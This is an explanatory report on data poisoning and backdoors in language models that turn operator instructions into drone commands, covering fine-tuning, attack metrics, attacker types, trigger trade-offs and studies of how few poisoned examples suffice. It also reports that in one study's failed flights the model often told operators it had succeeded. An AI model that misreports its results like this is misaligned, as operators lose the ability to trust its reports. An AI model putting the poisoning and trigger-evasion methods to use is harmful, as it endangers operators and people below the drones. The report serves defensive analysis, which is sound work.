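# Data poisoning of drone command models and how poisoned command data can be detected

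## How drone command models work and what they learn from

An onboard computer normally flies a drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), and a person steers it by radio or gives it a list of waypoints. In the past few years, engineers have begun to add a language model so that operators can give the computer orders in ordinary words. A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A command model is a language model that turns an operator's instruction into a command a robot can execute, and it usually learns to do this from a file of examples. Data poisoning means corrupting these examples on purpose so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. The amount of harm and the difficulty of detecting it depend on what the examples look like and on what happens to the model's output before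 it reaches the motors.

Few of these systems are in daily use. In *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects*, Chen, Que and colleagues (2025) searched 997 papers and kept 74 that dealt with both language models and drones. About a third of the 74 covered parsing operators' commands, and slightly more covered generating control commands. But of the 52 developers they surveyed, only about 40% had tried to use a language model with a drone, and 19% of teams had deployed one (which is consistent with four of the 21 developers who had tried). Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulators and test sets, and only a handful of real aircraft have been involved.

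### From a sentence to the motors

Suppose an operator types: "Battery's nearly flat, bring it home and stay at 80 metres." A command model might output this:

```json
{
  "command_type": "Emergency",
  "action": "return_to_base",
  "altitude": 80
}
```

The format is JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), plain text in which each named field has a value. The instruction and the JSON make one command pair. This pair is invented and simplified. It follows the style of a dataset from *Privacy Preserving Federated Fine Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), by Ahmed, Anisi and colleagues at the University of Essex and elsewhere. The dataset's format has seven top-level fields.

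A parser, which is an ordinary program with no learning in it, splits the JSON into fields and values. If a bracket is missing, parsing fails and the drone gets no command. If parsing succeeds, more software translates the fields into messages for the flight controller, or autopilot, which is the onboard computer that estimates where the drone is and drives its motors. The two dominant open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, both accept messages in the MAVLink protocol.

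The language model works much more slowly than the autopilot. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) connected general-purpose language models, without any training on command pairs, to simulated and real quadcopters. One turn of the model took a median of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, while the autopilot corrected attitude and position hundreds of times a second. So the language model picks the manoeuvre or the destination, while the autopilot keeps the drone in the air and flies just as steadily to a wrong destination as to the right one.

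Ramos Silva and Burke also placed a server between the two. It checks every command against limits on altitude, speed and coordinates and against a geofence, a boundary the aircraft may not cross. The checks add about a tenth of a millisecond. They stop an order to climb to 5,000 metres, but not an order to fly to the wrong field inside the geofence.

Some newer systems produce no written command between the instruction and the action. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines a vision-language-action model as a single model that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. For example, given a forward camera view and the order to fly to a red building, it outputs a short sequence of position commands. Each training example combines an image, an instruction and the action that a demonstrator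 took. To find a bad example, an inspector would have to compare movements with images, which is harder than reading a line of JSON.

### What fine-tuning does to the model

Ahmed and colleagues started with TinyLlama, a small open model with 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *TinyLlama*, had trained it on roughly three passes over about 950 billion tokens, with about 70% general text and 30% program code. Ahmed and colleagues used a version further trained for chat. Such a model can handle English and brackets, but it has had no chance to learn which actions a particular drone accepts or what the drone's command fields are called.

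Fine-tuning fills that gap. It is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples for one task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write each example as a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y the wanted output. For a drone, x is the instruction and y the command. Training adjusts the parameters to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

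For every pair, training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability that the model gives to each token of the recorded command, given the instruction and the earlier part of the command. Nothing in the sum measures whether y is a sensible response to x. Poisoning can work because a pair with the wrong command moves the parameters by the same rule as a pair with the right one.

Changing all 1.1 billion parameters is expensive, so most of the drone projects described here use the shortcut that Hu and colleagues introduced, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

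W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, with r much smaller than d or k. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and r = 16, training adjusts about 65,500 numbers instead of 4.2 million. B starts at zero, so the added part has no effect before training, and any later effect comes from training on the command pairs. The result is a LoRA adapter, a small file of added weights that someone can store, send or swap separately from the model. In the Essex system, the adapter holds about 4.5 million numbers and takes up 18 megabytes, compared with roughly 4.4 gigabytes for the whole model.

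An experiment with robot swarms gives some idea of what an adapter learns. *CommandSwarm* (2026) fine-tuned Falcon3, a 10-billion-parameter model, to turn instructions into behaviour trees, which are branching plans of robot actions, and tested it on 50 examples that it had not trained on. With no worked examples in the prompt, the parser accepted none of the original model's outputs and 72% of the fine-tuned model's. With two, it accepted 94% and 98% respectively. Much of the gain was therefore in format and vocabulary, which examples in the prompt can also supply. However, a tree that the parser accepts can still send the robots to the wrong place.

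### The Essex command pairs

The dataset has 14,446 command pairs covering 34 possible actions in six mission categories: navigation, surveillance, inspection, emergency, formation and status reporting. Ahmed and colleagues generated all the pairs with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the instructions and commands together in batches of 25, at a setting that encourages varied wording. The prompt set ranges for values, such as 5 to 400 metres for altitude and 1 to 25 metres per second for speed. It also specified four levels of formality, from clipped military phrasing to casual speech. About 70% of the pairs contain one action and 25% chain several together. The other 5% are deliberately ambiguous, and the correct output for these flags the missing information.

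Every pair then went through automatic validation of three things:

- the command is valid JSON
- its values lie within the permitted ranges
- its category and action belong to the fixed list

The team also removed near-duplicate instructions, defined as those with a cosine similarity (a numerical measure of how alike two texts are) above 0.95. These checks are a sensible guard against sloppy output, but none of them compares the command with the instruction. If "land now" were paired with a well-formed command to climb to 100 metres, the pair would pass all three. An accidental mismatch produced by GPT-4o-mini could pass in the same way, and Ahmed and colleagues describe no human review that might have caught one.

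The dataset had 12,033 pairs for training, 1,203 for validation (choosing settings) and 1,210 for the final test, with all six categories in each part. The paper acknowledges that real operators may phrase instructions differently, leave out different details and face situations that a language model would not invent. The test instructions came from the same generator as the training instructions, so a good test score is only limited evidence that the model would handle real operators' instructions well.

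### Training on code or on sub-goals instead

Drone command models can also produce output in formats other than JSON, such as program code. In *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments*, Feng, Snoussi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CodeT5 to write code for AirSim, a drone simulator. For simple orders, they used ChatGPT to generate training pairs, each containing a sentence and a snippet of Python. For harder tasks, such as tracking an object, they used code written by developers. The system shows the user each generated line and waits for a "y" or an "n" before running it.

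Feng and colleagues give no accuracy figure, but one of their published examples contains an error that no attack caused. The user asks the drone to move forward 2 metres, and the model produces `moveByVelocityAsync(2, 0, 0, duration=2)`. In AirSim that function takes speeds in metres per second and a duration in seconds, so the drone would fly at 2 metres per second for 2 seconds and cover about 4 metres. The line looks plausible because the right number appears in it twice, and the user pressed "y".

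In *UAV-VLN*, Saxena, Raghuvanshi and Goveas (2025) started from TinyLlama, as Ahmed and colleagues did, but trained it to produce sub-goals, using just over 1,000 instructions with matching plans. An order to visit a pink bridge and then a basketball court becomes a list: ascend to 10 metres, go near the bridge, hover, go to the court, descend to 3 metres, hover. A separate planner turns each item into low-level commands, and an object detector finds the bridge and the court in the camera image. The simulated drone carried a Pixhawk, a common flight controller.

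Based on the published percentages, the full system completed 53 of 60 simulated tasks. It completed 47 with TinyLlama before fine-tuning, and 13 with the fine-tuned model and a weaker object detector. The language model was the same in the first and last runs, so a drone may fly to the wrong place even when nothing is wrong with its command model or training examples.

### How often a clean model is wrong

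The Essex model, trained on the 12,033 pairs with no poisoning, produced valid JSON every time. It chose the right command type in 99.4% of cases and the right action in 88.4%. The errors were not spread evenly:

| Category | Pairs in dataset | Test samples in results table | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 4,334 | 167 | 80.8% |
| Surveillance | 3,611 | 104 | 88.5% |
| Inspection | 2,167 | 88 | 89.8% |
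| Emergency | 1,445 | 43 | 97.7% |
| Formation | 1,445 | 42 | 97.6% |
| Status | 1,444 | 50 | 94.0% |
| All | 14,446 | 494 | 88.4% |

Navigation has the most training pairs but the worst score. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the poor score to navigation's more complicated parameters: latitude, longitude, altitude, speed and heading.

The paper's text reports 1,210 test samples for this model, but the categories in the table add up to 494. Averaging the category scores over those 494 samples gives almost exactly the headline figures, so the headline figures may well be based on the smaller sample. That would widen the uncertainty on action accuracy from about ±2 to about ±3 percentage points, which is not enough to change the overall conclusion.

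Even without an attack, a little under one action in eight is wrong. Some of these errors may be faults in the reference answers, which GPT-4o-mini also generated. However, the two accuracy scores ignore the numbers in a command. The team's remaining score, BLEU, measures character overlap between two texts, and the team points out that it would barely change if a latitude were off by 0.01 degrees. That error is about 1.1 kilometres on the ground.

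Other unpoisoned systems do no better. *Autonomous Navigation of Cloud-Controlled Quadcopters in Confined Spaces* (2025) describes a model of 360 million parameters that was fine-tuned on synthetic sensor records to output velocities and a heading. It reached 68% accuracy. In the flights by Ramos Silva and Burke, 124 of 1,037 scored trials failed, some because of server faults, and in half of the failures the model told the operator it had succeeded.

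A wrong command is therefore very weak evidence of poisoning. If an operator gives 1,000 ordinary orders to a model like the Essex one, it will get about 116 of the actions wrong, and that number will vary by ten or so between batches by chance. Counting errors wouldn't reveal an attack that added five more. Five extra errors in the command type would be easier to notice, because the clean model makes only about six per 1,000 orders. But the operator would still need to know which orders the model had got wrong, and in the field there is no list of correct commands to check against.

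## What data poisoning is and who could poison command data

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines data poisoning as deliberately injecting malicious samples into a training set to manipulate the model's behaviour, including existing samples that an attacker has modified. With command data, an attacker might add, alter or remove pairs. A drone command model may also give a wrong command because it is a weak model or because somebody labelled its examples carelessly, but neither is poisoning, which requires a deliberate change to the training examples.

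A command pair consists of an instruction and a command. Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker changes only the command, only the instruction, or both. Most backdoor attacks in their survey change both. If only the command has changed, it usually contradicts the instruction, so a reader who compares the two can spot the problem.

### Three aims

The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything. If someone shuffled the commands in a few thousand pairs, so that "land" was paired with a survey pattern and "hover" with a climb, the model would fail often. Its owner would probably notice before deployment and not use it. The owner would still lose the model and some months of work, which may be all the attacker wanted.

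An attacker may also aim to change one behaviour, without a trigger, and leave the rest alone. The model might, for example, answer every request to return to base with a command that sets the altitude 20 metres too low. Anyone who gave the order and looked at the altitude could see the fault. But the two accuracy scores that Ahmed and colleagues used for the Essex model don't cover the numbers in a command, so the poisoned model would score as well as a sound one.

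A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a backdoored model might handle every order properly except those that mention a certain building, for which it outputs a landing command. Ordinary testing will miss this unless a test order names the building. The distinction between a backdoor and a triggerless change is not sharp, because if the trigger is a word that operators use every day, the bad behaviour will appear in ordinary tests and flights, much as it would without a trigger.

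### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers usually describe a backdoor with three numbers, each from its own set of test instructions. Let f(x) be the command that the model gives for instruction x. Let T be a set of instructions that contain the trigger, O a set of ordinary instructions, and N a set of instructions with something that resembles the trigger but isn't it. Then:

Attack success rate = (number of x in T for which f(x) is what the attacker wanted) / (size of T)

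Clean accuracy = (number of x in O for which f(x) is correct) / (size of O)

Near-trigger accuracy = (number of x in N for which f(x) is correct) / (size of N)

Suppose the trigger is the phrase "grey barn" and the attacker wants the drone to land. If 188 of 200 orders with that phrase produce a landing command, the attack success rate is 94%. Orders that mention a "grey shed" or a "red barn" belong in N. A careful attacker wants all three numbers to be high, because a backdoor that also responds to grey sheds will go off by accident and attract attention. Low near-trigger accuracy helps a defender, because a rough guess at the trigger may be enough to set off the backdoor in testing.

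The definition of "correct" varies between papers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained text models to switch from English to German after a trigger. When measuring clean accuracy, they counted any response to a prompt without the trigger as correct if it stayed in English, regardless of quality. The unpoisoned Essex model would score close to 100% by that standard, because it has no backdoor behaviour, but it scores 88.4% on actions by the stricter standard used here. A clean accuracy of 88% for a poisoned command model might therefore mean that the poisoning did no collateral damage, and the only way to know is to compare it with a model trained on the same pairs without the poisoned ones.

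The attack success rate also needs a baseline. If an unpoisoned model wrongly outputs a landing command for 2% of the orders in T, two percentage points of the poisoned model's rate are not due to the attack.

Poisoned pairs can also end up in the test set. Ahmed and colleagues generated all 14,446 of their pairs before setting aside 1,210 for the final test. If someone had added 100 poisoned pairs to the file before a random split of that size, about eight would have landed in the test set. The reference answers for those eight would be the attacker's, so a poisoned model would gain marks for giving the wrong command and a sound model would lose them. Measuring poisoning therefore requires test answers from a source other than the suspect file.

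### Attacks that leave the training set alone

Jailbreaks and prompt injections can produce the same wrong command as data poisoning without changing the training data or the model's weights. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get past the model's restrictions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads while it is working, such as a mission update. Sensor spoofing changes the drone's sensor readings but not the command. For example, forged satellite signals can shift a drone's estimate of its position, so that it carries out a correct command in the wrong place.

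Directly editing a model's weights is closer to poisoning, because it leaves the model changed. Zhao and colleagues class it as a model attack, in which someone tampers with the network's parameters or structure. Writing about military systems in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Samuel White of the National University of Singapore similarly separates data poisoning from a "logic attack", which changes the algorithm, and from adversarial inputs, which White compares to camouflage.

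If the team still has its data, it can tell some of these apart by training a fresh model on the same examples. Bad behaviour caused by poisoned pairs should come back, while behaviour caused by edited weights should disappear. The test doesn't show intent, so it can't separate poisoning from honest mistakes, which are common. A developer of drones for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", said in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) that the difficulty is getting enough properly labelled and cleaned data, rather than enough raw data.

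The largest security test for language-model drone agents covers runtime attacks. In *α³-SecBench*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) extended simulated drone missions, written as multi-turn conversations, with 20,000 attack scenarios covering 175 types of threat. They then ran 23 existing language models on thousands of the resulting episodes, and overall scores ranged from 12.9% to 57.1%. The models often noticed that something was wrong but were less reliable at identifying the problem and responding safely.

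The list of threats includes poisoned model updates, backdoors and poisoned federated learning, so it would be easy to read the scores as a measure of resistance to poisoning. They are not. The benchmark delivers every attack through the observation, which is the bundle of telemetry, messages and tool results that the model receives at each turn:

õₜ = oₜ ⊕ ψ(e, t) while attack event e is active, and õₜ = oₜ otherwise

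Here oₜ is the normal observation at turn t, ψ is the attack's payload, and ⊕ overwrites or adds only the affected fields. No model learns from a poisoned example. For a poisoning threat, the model under test receives symptoms consistent with such an attack, plus a coarse hint about the type of threat and the part of the system involved. It earns credit for raising an alert within three turns and then taking a safe action such as hovering or returning home. This tests whether an unpoisoned model reacts sensibly to signs of trouble. If an attacker had poisoned the command model itself, they would have changed the same component that is responsible for raising the alert.

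### Three borderline cases

An annotator might enter an altitude in feet in a field that the drone reads in metres. An order to climb to 100 metres would then get the value 328, and a model that learns from enough such pairs will send drones more than three times as high as ordered. The Essex validator accepts altitudes from 5 to 400, so it would pass this pair. It would catch the mistake only for heights above about 122 metres, which is 400 feet.

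A bad training pair counts as poisoning only if the annotator wrote it knowingly, although the file and the resulting model would be identical either way. A detector that looks only at the pairs can therefore find bad examples but can't establish poisoning. The pattern of errors may offer a clue. If an annotator makes the same error in every altitude, it looks like a habit, but if the error appears only in orders about one site, it looks more suspicious. Someone would still have to ask the annotator to find out whether it was deliberate.

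If someone corrupts a data generator, whether its output counts as poisoned depends on that person's intention. GPT-4o-mini wrote every pair in the Essex dataset. There is no sign that anything was wrong with it, but suppose somebody had tampered with a similar generator so that some of its drone commands were subtly wrong. The team using it would have changed nothing on purpose, but the data would still be poisoned if whoever tampered with the generator meant the bad pairs to end up in training sets, even without knowing whose. If that person had corrupted the generator for an unrelated reason and the bad pairs were a side effect, the data would be contaminated but not poisoned. The distinction would make no practical difference to the team, since its records would accurately show in either case that an approved generator wrote every pair on schedule.

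The third case is a LoRA adapter that a drone operator downloads. The publisher trained it on poisoned pairs, and the operator receives only the finished weights. This fits the definition of data poisoning, because someone deliberately put bad examples into a training set. However, the operator can't tell whether the definition applies, because weights trained on poisoned pairs look like weights edited by hand, and nobody can run the retraining test without the pairs. The operator can still examine the weights and test the model's behaviour.

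### Who could do it

Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can modify a fixed number of training examples in any way and who wants the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. The table lists five quite different kinds of people who fit this description for command data.

| Who | What they can change | What they know | What the defender can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset contributor | The pairs they submit | The published format and their own pairs, but seldom the rest of the set | Every submitted pair, and who sent it if the project keeps records |
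| Labelling contractor | The commands attached to other people's instructions, possibly across the whole set | The labelling rules, much of the data and often the quality checks | The finished pairs, and a second labeller's answers if the defender pays for them |
| Synthetic-data supplier | Both halves of every pair it generates | The customer's specification, and so the drone's command fields | The pairs and the specification, but usually not the generator |
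| Compromised drone in a fleet | Its own pairs and the model update it sends to the server | The shared model and its own data, but not other drones' data | The update, but not the pairs behind it |
| Adapter publisher | The pairs, the training settings and the finished weights | The base model and the task, but not exactly how each customer words orders | The weights and the model's behaviour, and the pairs only if the publisher releases them |

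Research on web data often treats the contributor as a possible attacker, but this type of attacker seems the least relevant to current drone projects. Neither Ahmed and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues accepted pairs from the public. Both used a language model to generate some or all of their pairs, so the synthetic-data supplier is the possible attacker that best fits their practice.

In May 2026, the aerospace and electronic systems society of the engineering body IEEE invited solutions for federated learning that withstands poisoning and malicious updates across avionics and drones (IEEE AESS, 2026). Companies are beginning to combine synthetic data with fleet training. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* describes a partnership between AI Verse, a French firm that makes synthetic data, and Scaleout, a Swedish firm that works on federated learning.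 Their joint work is on computer vision, such as recognising enemy drones, and would have to be extended to cover command data. A buyer of such a system would have to trust both the supplier of the first examples and every machine that later contributes updates.

The rows also differ in whether the defender has the poisoned pairs. Pairs from a contributor or contractor are in the defender's own files. If the poison comes from a compromised drone or an adapter publisher, the pairs are on someone else's computer, so the defender can't use any method that needs to read them.

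### Whether the threat is realistic

For a backdoor in a command model to do harm, five things have to be true:

1. Someone who wants to poison the data can get at it.
2. The poisoned pairs survive whatever checking the data goes through.
3. The model learns the behaviour from them.
4. The trigger occurs while the drone is in use.
5. The drone carries out the command that results.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the overall probability is a product:

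P(harm) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4)

If each of the five terms were 0.8, their product would be about 0.33, and if each were 0.5, it would be about 0.03. These values are only illustrative, and the calculation is for one attempt by one attacker. The terms may also rise together, because an insider with access to the data probably knows how the organisation checks it and may know what its operators tend to say. Attacks that degrade the model generally, or change it without a trigger, don't need the fourth premise, but they are easier to catch.

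#### Access

Most of the recent evidence that outsiders handle military drone data concerns images. In August, Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Britain would be the first foreign partner to use Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian defence ministry platform with about 5 million battlefield images and video frames. Companies use the platform to train models to recognise tanks, artillery, infantry and aircraft. Up to 12 British defence firms can take part, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*.

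Private companies sell similar material. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) describes a collection of labelled footage that Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, offers to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. Its chief executive did not tell the reporter where the footage came from, though buyers may be able to find out. In 2025 the company won a contract worth up to $708 million over seven years to label data for a US intelligence agency, which shows how much labelling a government may hand to one outside firm. Nothing suggests that the company has done anything wrong.

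Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that the rise of AI analysis based on large amounts of data makes corrupting data a possible military strategy. They focus on software that helps commanders make decisions. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti goes further and recommends that the United States covertly poison its adversaries' data. Conti lists foreign laboratories, academic programmes, military contractors and data repositories as routes for doing this, and warns that the United States is also exposed because it relies on open, commercial and foreign-derived datasets. The examples are about reconnaissance, targeting and logistics, and neither publication is about models that turn an operator's words into drone commands.

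The main objection is that people can use data without being able to change it. Mukhina reports that the British firms will train their models without the data leaving Ukraine's protected system. Euromaidan Press reports an announcement by Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, that partners will be able to train models without direct access to sensitive information. In the same article, Walrus called security the primary concern, but the worry was that images could reveal locations and tactics. Sharing of this kind lets many more people use the data, but perhaps none of them can change it. The people who can alter the examples are still those who collect, label and administer them. Conti accepts that a compromised engineer inside would have the best chance of success, but calls this the most difficult and riskiest method.

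Enemy forces also appear in battlefield footage and partly decide what the cameras see, but they don't normally write the orders that a drone's operators give. So the reports on imagery probably overstate how easily an outsider could tamper with command pairs. Only the research team and OpenAI wrote or handled the pairs in the Essex dataset before training.

A documented case of data poisoning would be stronger evidence, but neither White nor Conti gives one. White writes in Articles of War that data poisoning "will continue to occur both in peace and in war", which implies that it already happens. Conti writes of human agents who insert poisoned data that "this is not hypothetical", but supports the claim with a statistic about how many Chinese doctoral students in AI stay in the United States after graduating. That is relevant to who might gain access, but doesn't show that anyone has poisoned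 data. Official concern is easier to document. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026) reports that the US Army has asked industry for ways to identify data poisoning and certify training datasets. The Army will accept proposals until March 2031, so it presumably doesn't regard the problem as solved.

White also suggests that cases might be hard to find because poisoning is mostly something states would do before a conflict, long before anyone uses the system, and its effects can appear far from the act. That is plausible, but very few attempts would explain the absence of cases equally well.

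#### Survival of curation

A drone command that is well formed but wrong passes every check in the Essex validator. Zhao and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt curation. Deep learning uses so much data from so many sources that thoroughly inspecting every sample is impractical.

That reason is much weaker for command pairs. At ten seconds each, one person could read all 14,446 Essex pairs in about 40 hours. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned on just over 1,000 instructions, which one person could read in an afternoon. A reader would catch "land now" paired with a climb but would be less likely to catch a plausible altitude that was 20 metres too low. The published projects could curate their data far better than they do, and the second premise holds today partly because nobody has done this checking.

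#### Learning

The best evidence for the third premise comes from text-only models. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The model learned to do this while still behaving normally on ordinary and near-trigger inputs. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. Zhao and colleagues explain more generally that large networks have enough capacity to memorise odd examples without getting noticeably worse at everything else.

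This may not carry over to drones, for two reasons. First, choosing whether to refuse or comply is simpler than filling in the right fields of a structured command, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned examples. Second, backdoors can fade with further training on clean data, which gradually lowered the attack success rate in their language-switching experiment. They also state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack, because they did not test whether backdoors planted early survive realistic later training.

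The second point helps drone operators less than it might seem to. Fine-tuning on command pairs is typically the last training a command model gets, so a model backdoored at that stage would get no further clean training unless the team updates it.

#### The trigger in use

Somebody has to say the trigger or put it where the model will read or see it. The simplest case is an operator who says it unknowingly because the attacker chose a phrase that comes up naturally, such as a place name. An accomplice among the operators could say it on purpose. Otherwise, the attacker has to deliver it from outside. Ferrag and colleagues include mission updates and messages between agents among the channels an attacker might reach, and text that arrives this way could contain a trigger. For a vision-language-action model, the trigger could be an object in front of the camera.

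The first route involves a trade-off, because a rare phrase may never come up in use and a common one may come up in testing. Suppose the phrase occurs in one order per 1,000, and the owner tests the model on 1,210 orders like those that operators give. The chance that at least one test order contains the phrase is 1 − 0.999¹²¹⁰, or about 70%. But a model like the Essex one would get about 140 of those 1,210 actions wrong anyway, so the tester would need some reason to look twice at the triggered failure. An attacker could therefore use a fairly common trigger, though this would be harder if clean models were more accurate.

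The route from outside faces a stronger objection, which is that anyone who can insert text into a drone's orders could insert a false order and wouldn't need a backdoor. This is a good argument against scenarios in which the attacker already controls the command link. It has less force where someone can supply text but has no authority to give orders, for example by naming a site on a shared map. How often that happens depends on the system, and the α³-SecBench results don't help, because no model in the benchmark had a trained-in trigger.

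#### Execution

A poisoned model's output is only text or a short sequence of positions until other software acts on it. Limits like those on Ramos Silva and Burke's server would probably stop an attack that depended on an extreme command. A command that sent the drone to a permitted but wrong place could pass those limits, and a user who had to approve it might do so, as the user in Feng and colleagues' example approved a faulty line of code.

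## How many poisoned examples change a model's behaviour

There are two competing claims about how many poisoned examples a model needs to learn a backdoor. One is that it depends on the poison rate, so an attacker must poison a certain share of the training set, say 1%. The other is that it depends on the poison count, so the same number of examples is enough whatever the size of the set. In a set of 1,000 examples, a 1% rate and a count of ten are the same. In a set of 100,000, a 1% rate means 1,000 poisoned examples, while the count is still ten.

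Collecting more clean pairs gives some protection if an attack's success depends on the proportion of poisoned pairs in the training data. If it depends on their number, more clean pairs give almost no protection and make the poisoned ones harder to find. The relevant experiments used text-only models and robot arms, and none used drone commands.

### Early studies with a fixed dataset size

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues put between 20 and 400 poisoned examples into a fine-tuning set of roughly 5,000, aiming to make text models treat any passage that mentioned a chosen name as positive. With enough poisoned examples, models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misjudged nearly all negative passages containing the name, including passages from 13 datasets outside the training set. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter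 model made this mistake more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter model.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, at poison rates of 0.5% to 2%. Larger models generally picked up the bad behaviour more readily, although the Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. Every training set had 5,000 examples, so the number of poisoned examples rose with the rate, from 25 to 100, and the effects of the two can't be separated. Wan and colleagues reported counts rather than rates, but their results have the same problem because they didn't vary the amount of clean data either.

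Souly and colleagues criticise earlier work on fine-tuning in general, including PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark of poisoning in preference training. They say that studies often reported a rate, but none tested how the success of poisoning changed with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

### 250 documents in pretraining

Poisoning large models looked impractical when attackers were thought to need a fixed share of the training data. An earlier study of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

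The researchers tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every combination three times. The documents were meant to plant a crude backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

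The attack's success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's text. A rise of more than 50 counted as a working backdoor. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

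The larger models in these runs were also trained on more text, so the effect of model size could have hidden the effect of the amount of text, or the reverse. The team therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the same number of poisoned documents still worked.

A second experiment more directly separated the effect of the poison rate from that of the number of poisoned examples. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. At a low rate, the model processed much more clean text before reaching a given number of poisoned examples, but the attack success rate at that point was about the same.

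The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when the team packed many of them into each training batch. Training adjusts the parameters once per batch, which is called a gradient step. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps that include poisoned data, but they did not test this hypothesis separately. Fifty poisoned examples influence 50 steps if each is in a different batch, but only five if they are packed into five batches. This effect would make little difference to an ordinary attack, because a few poisoned examples in a large shuffled dataset mostly land in different batches.

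### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning is closer to what drone projects do. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 question-answer pairs, with a backdoor that again made the model switch to German. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned pairs, which is 5–9% of the smallest set and 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

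They also fitted an equation to these results, with n for the size of the set and β for the poison count:

Attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

At a fixed success rate, β grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises β by only about five. The equation is a better guide to how β grows than to its actual value, because it puts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned pairs, fewer than the experiments needed. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

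The team also taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and found the same pattern over the same range of sizes. For every poisoned example, they added one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Half of the harmful requests were therefore poisoned however large the set was, and only the harmless material grew. This experiment alone doesn't show what happens when the clean data contains more examples of the same kind as the poisoned ones. The German experiment is better evidence on this, because its clean and poisoned questions came from the same pool.

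The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, affected the number of poisoned pairs needed more than the amount of clean data did. In sets of 1,000 pairs, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the team reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting. A hundredfold increase in data had a much smaller effect. The model's owner normally chooses the learning rate without considering poisoning.

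A small number of examples can also help a model's owner weaken a backdoor. When the team further trained GPT-3.5 models that had learned the German backdoor, about 100 German questions with English answers cut the attack success rate to below 30%. However, the owner has to know roughly what the bad behaviour is to write examples against it.

### Twenty-five examples in a LoRA adapter

The published drone projects mostly train small adapters on modest datasets. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studies poisoning at that scale. The model classified users' chatbot messages as harmless or as prompt injections, and its clean training set had 546 messages. Lelle added poisoned messages, each a prompt injection with a trigger phrase and the label "benign", and then measured how often the trigger got other injections past the classifier.

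The base models were Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and the 7-billion version. Figures without a note are averages of three runs:

| Poisoned examples added | Attack success, 1.5 billion | Attack success, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% (one run) | 26% |
| 10 | 2% (one run) | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% (one run) |
| 25 | 100% (one run) | 100% (one run) |

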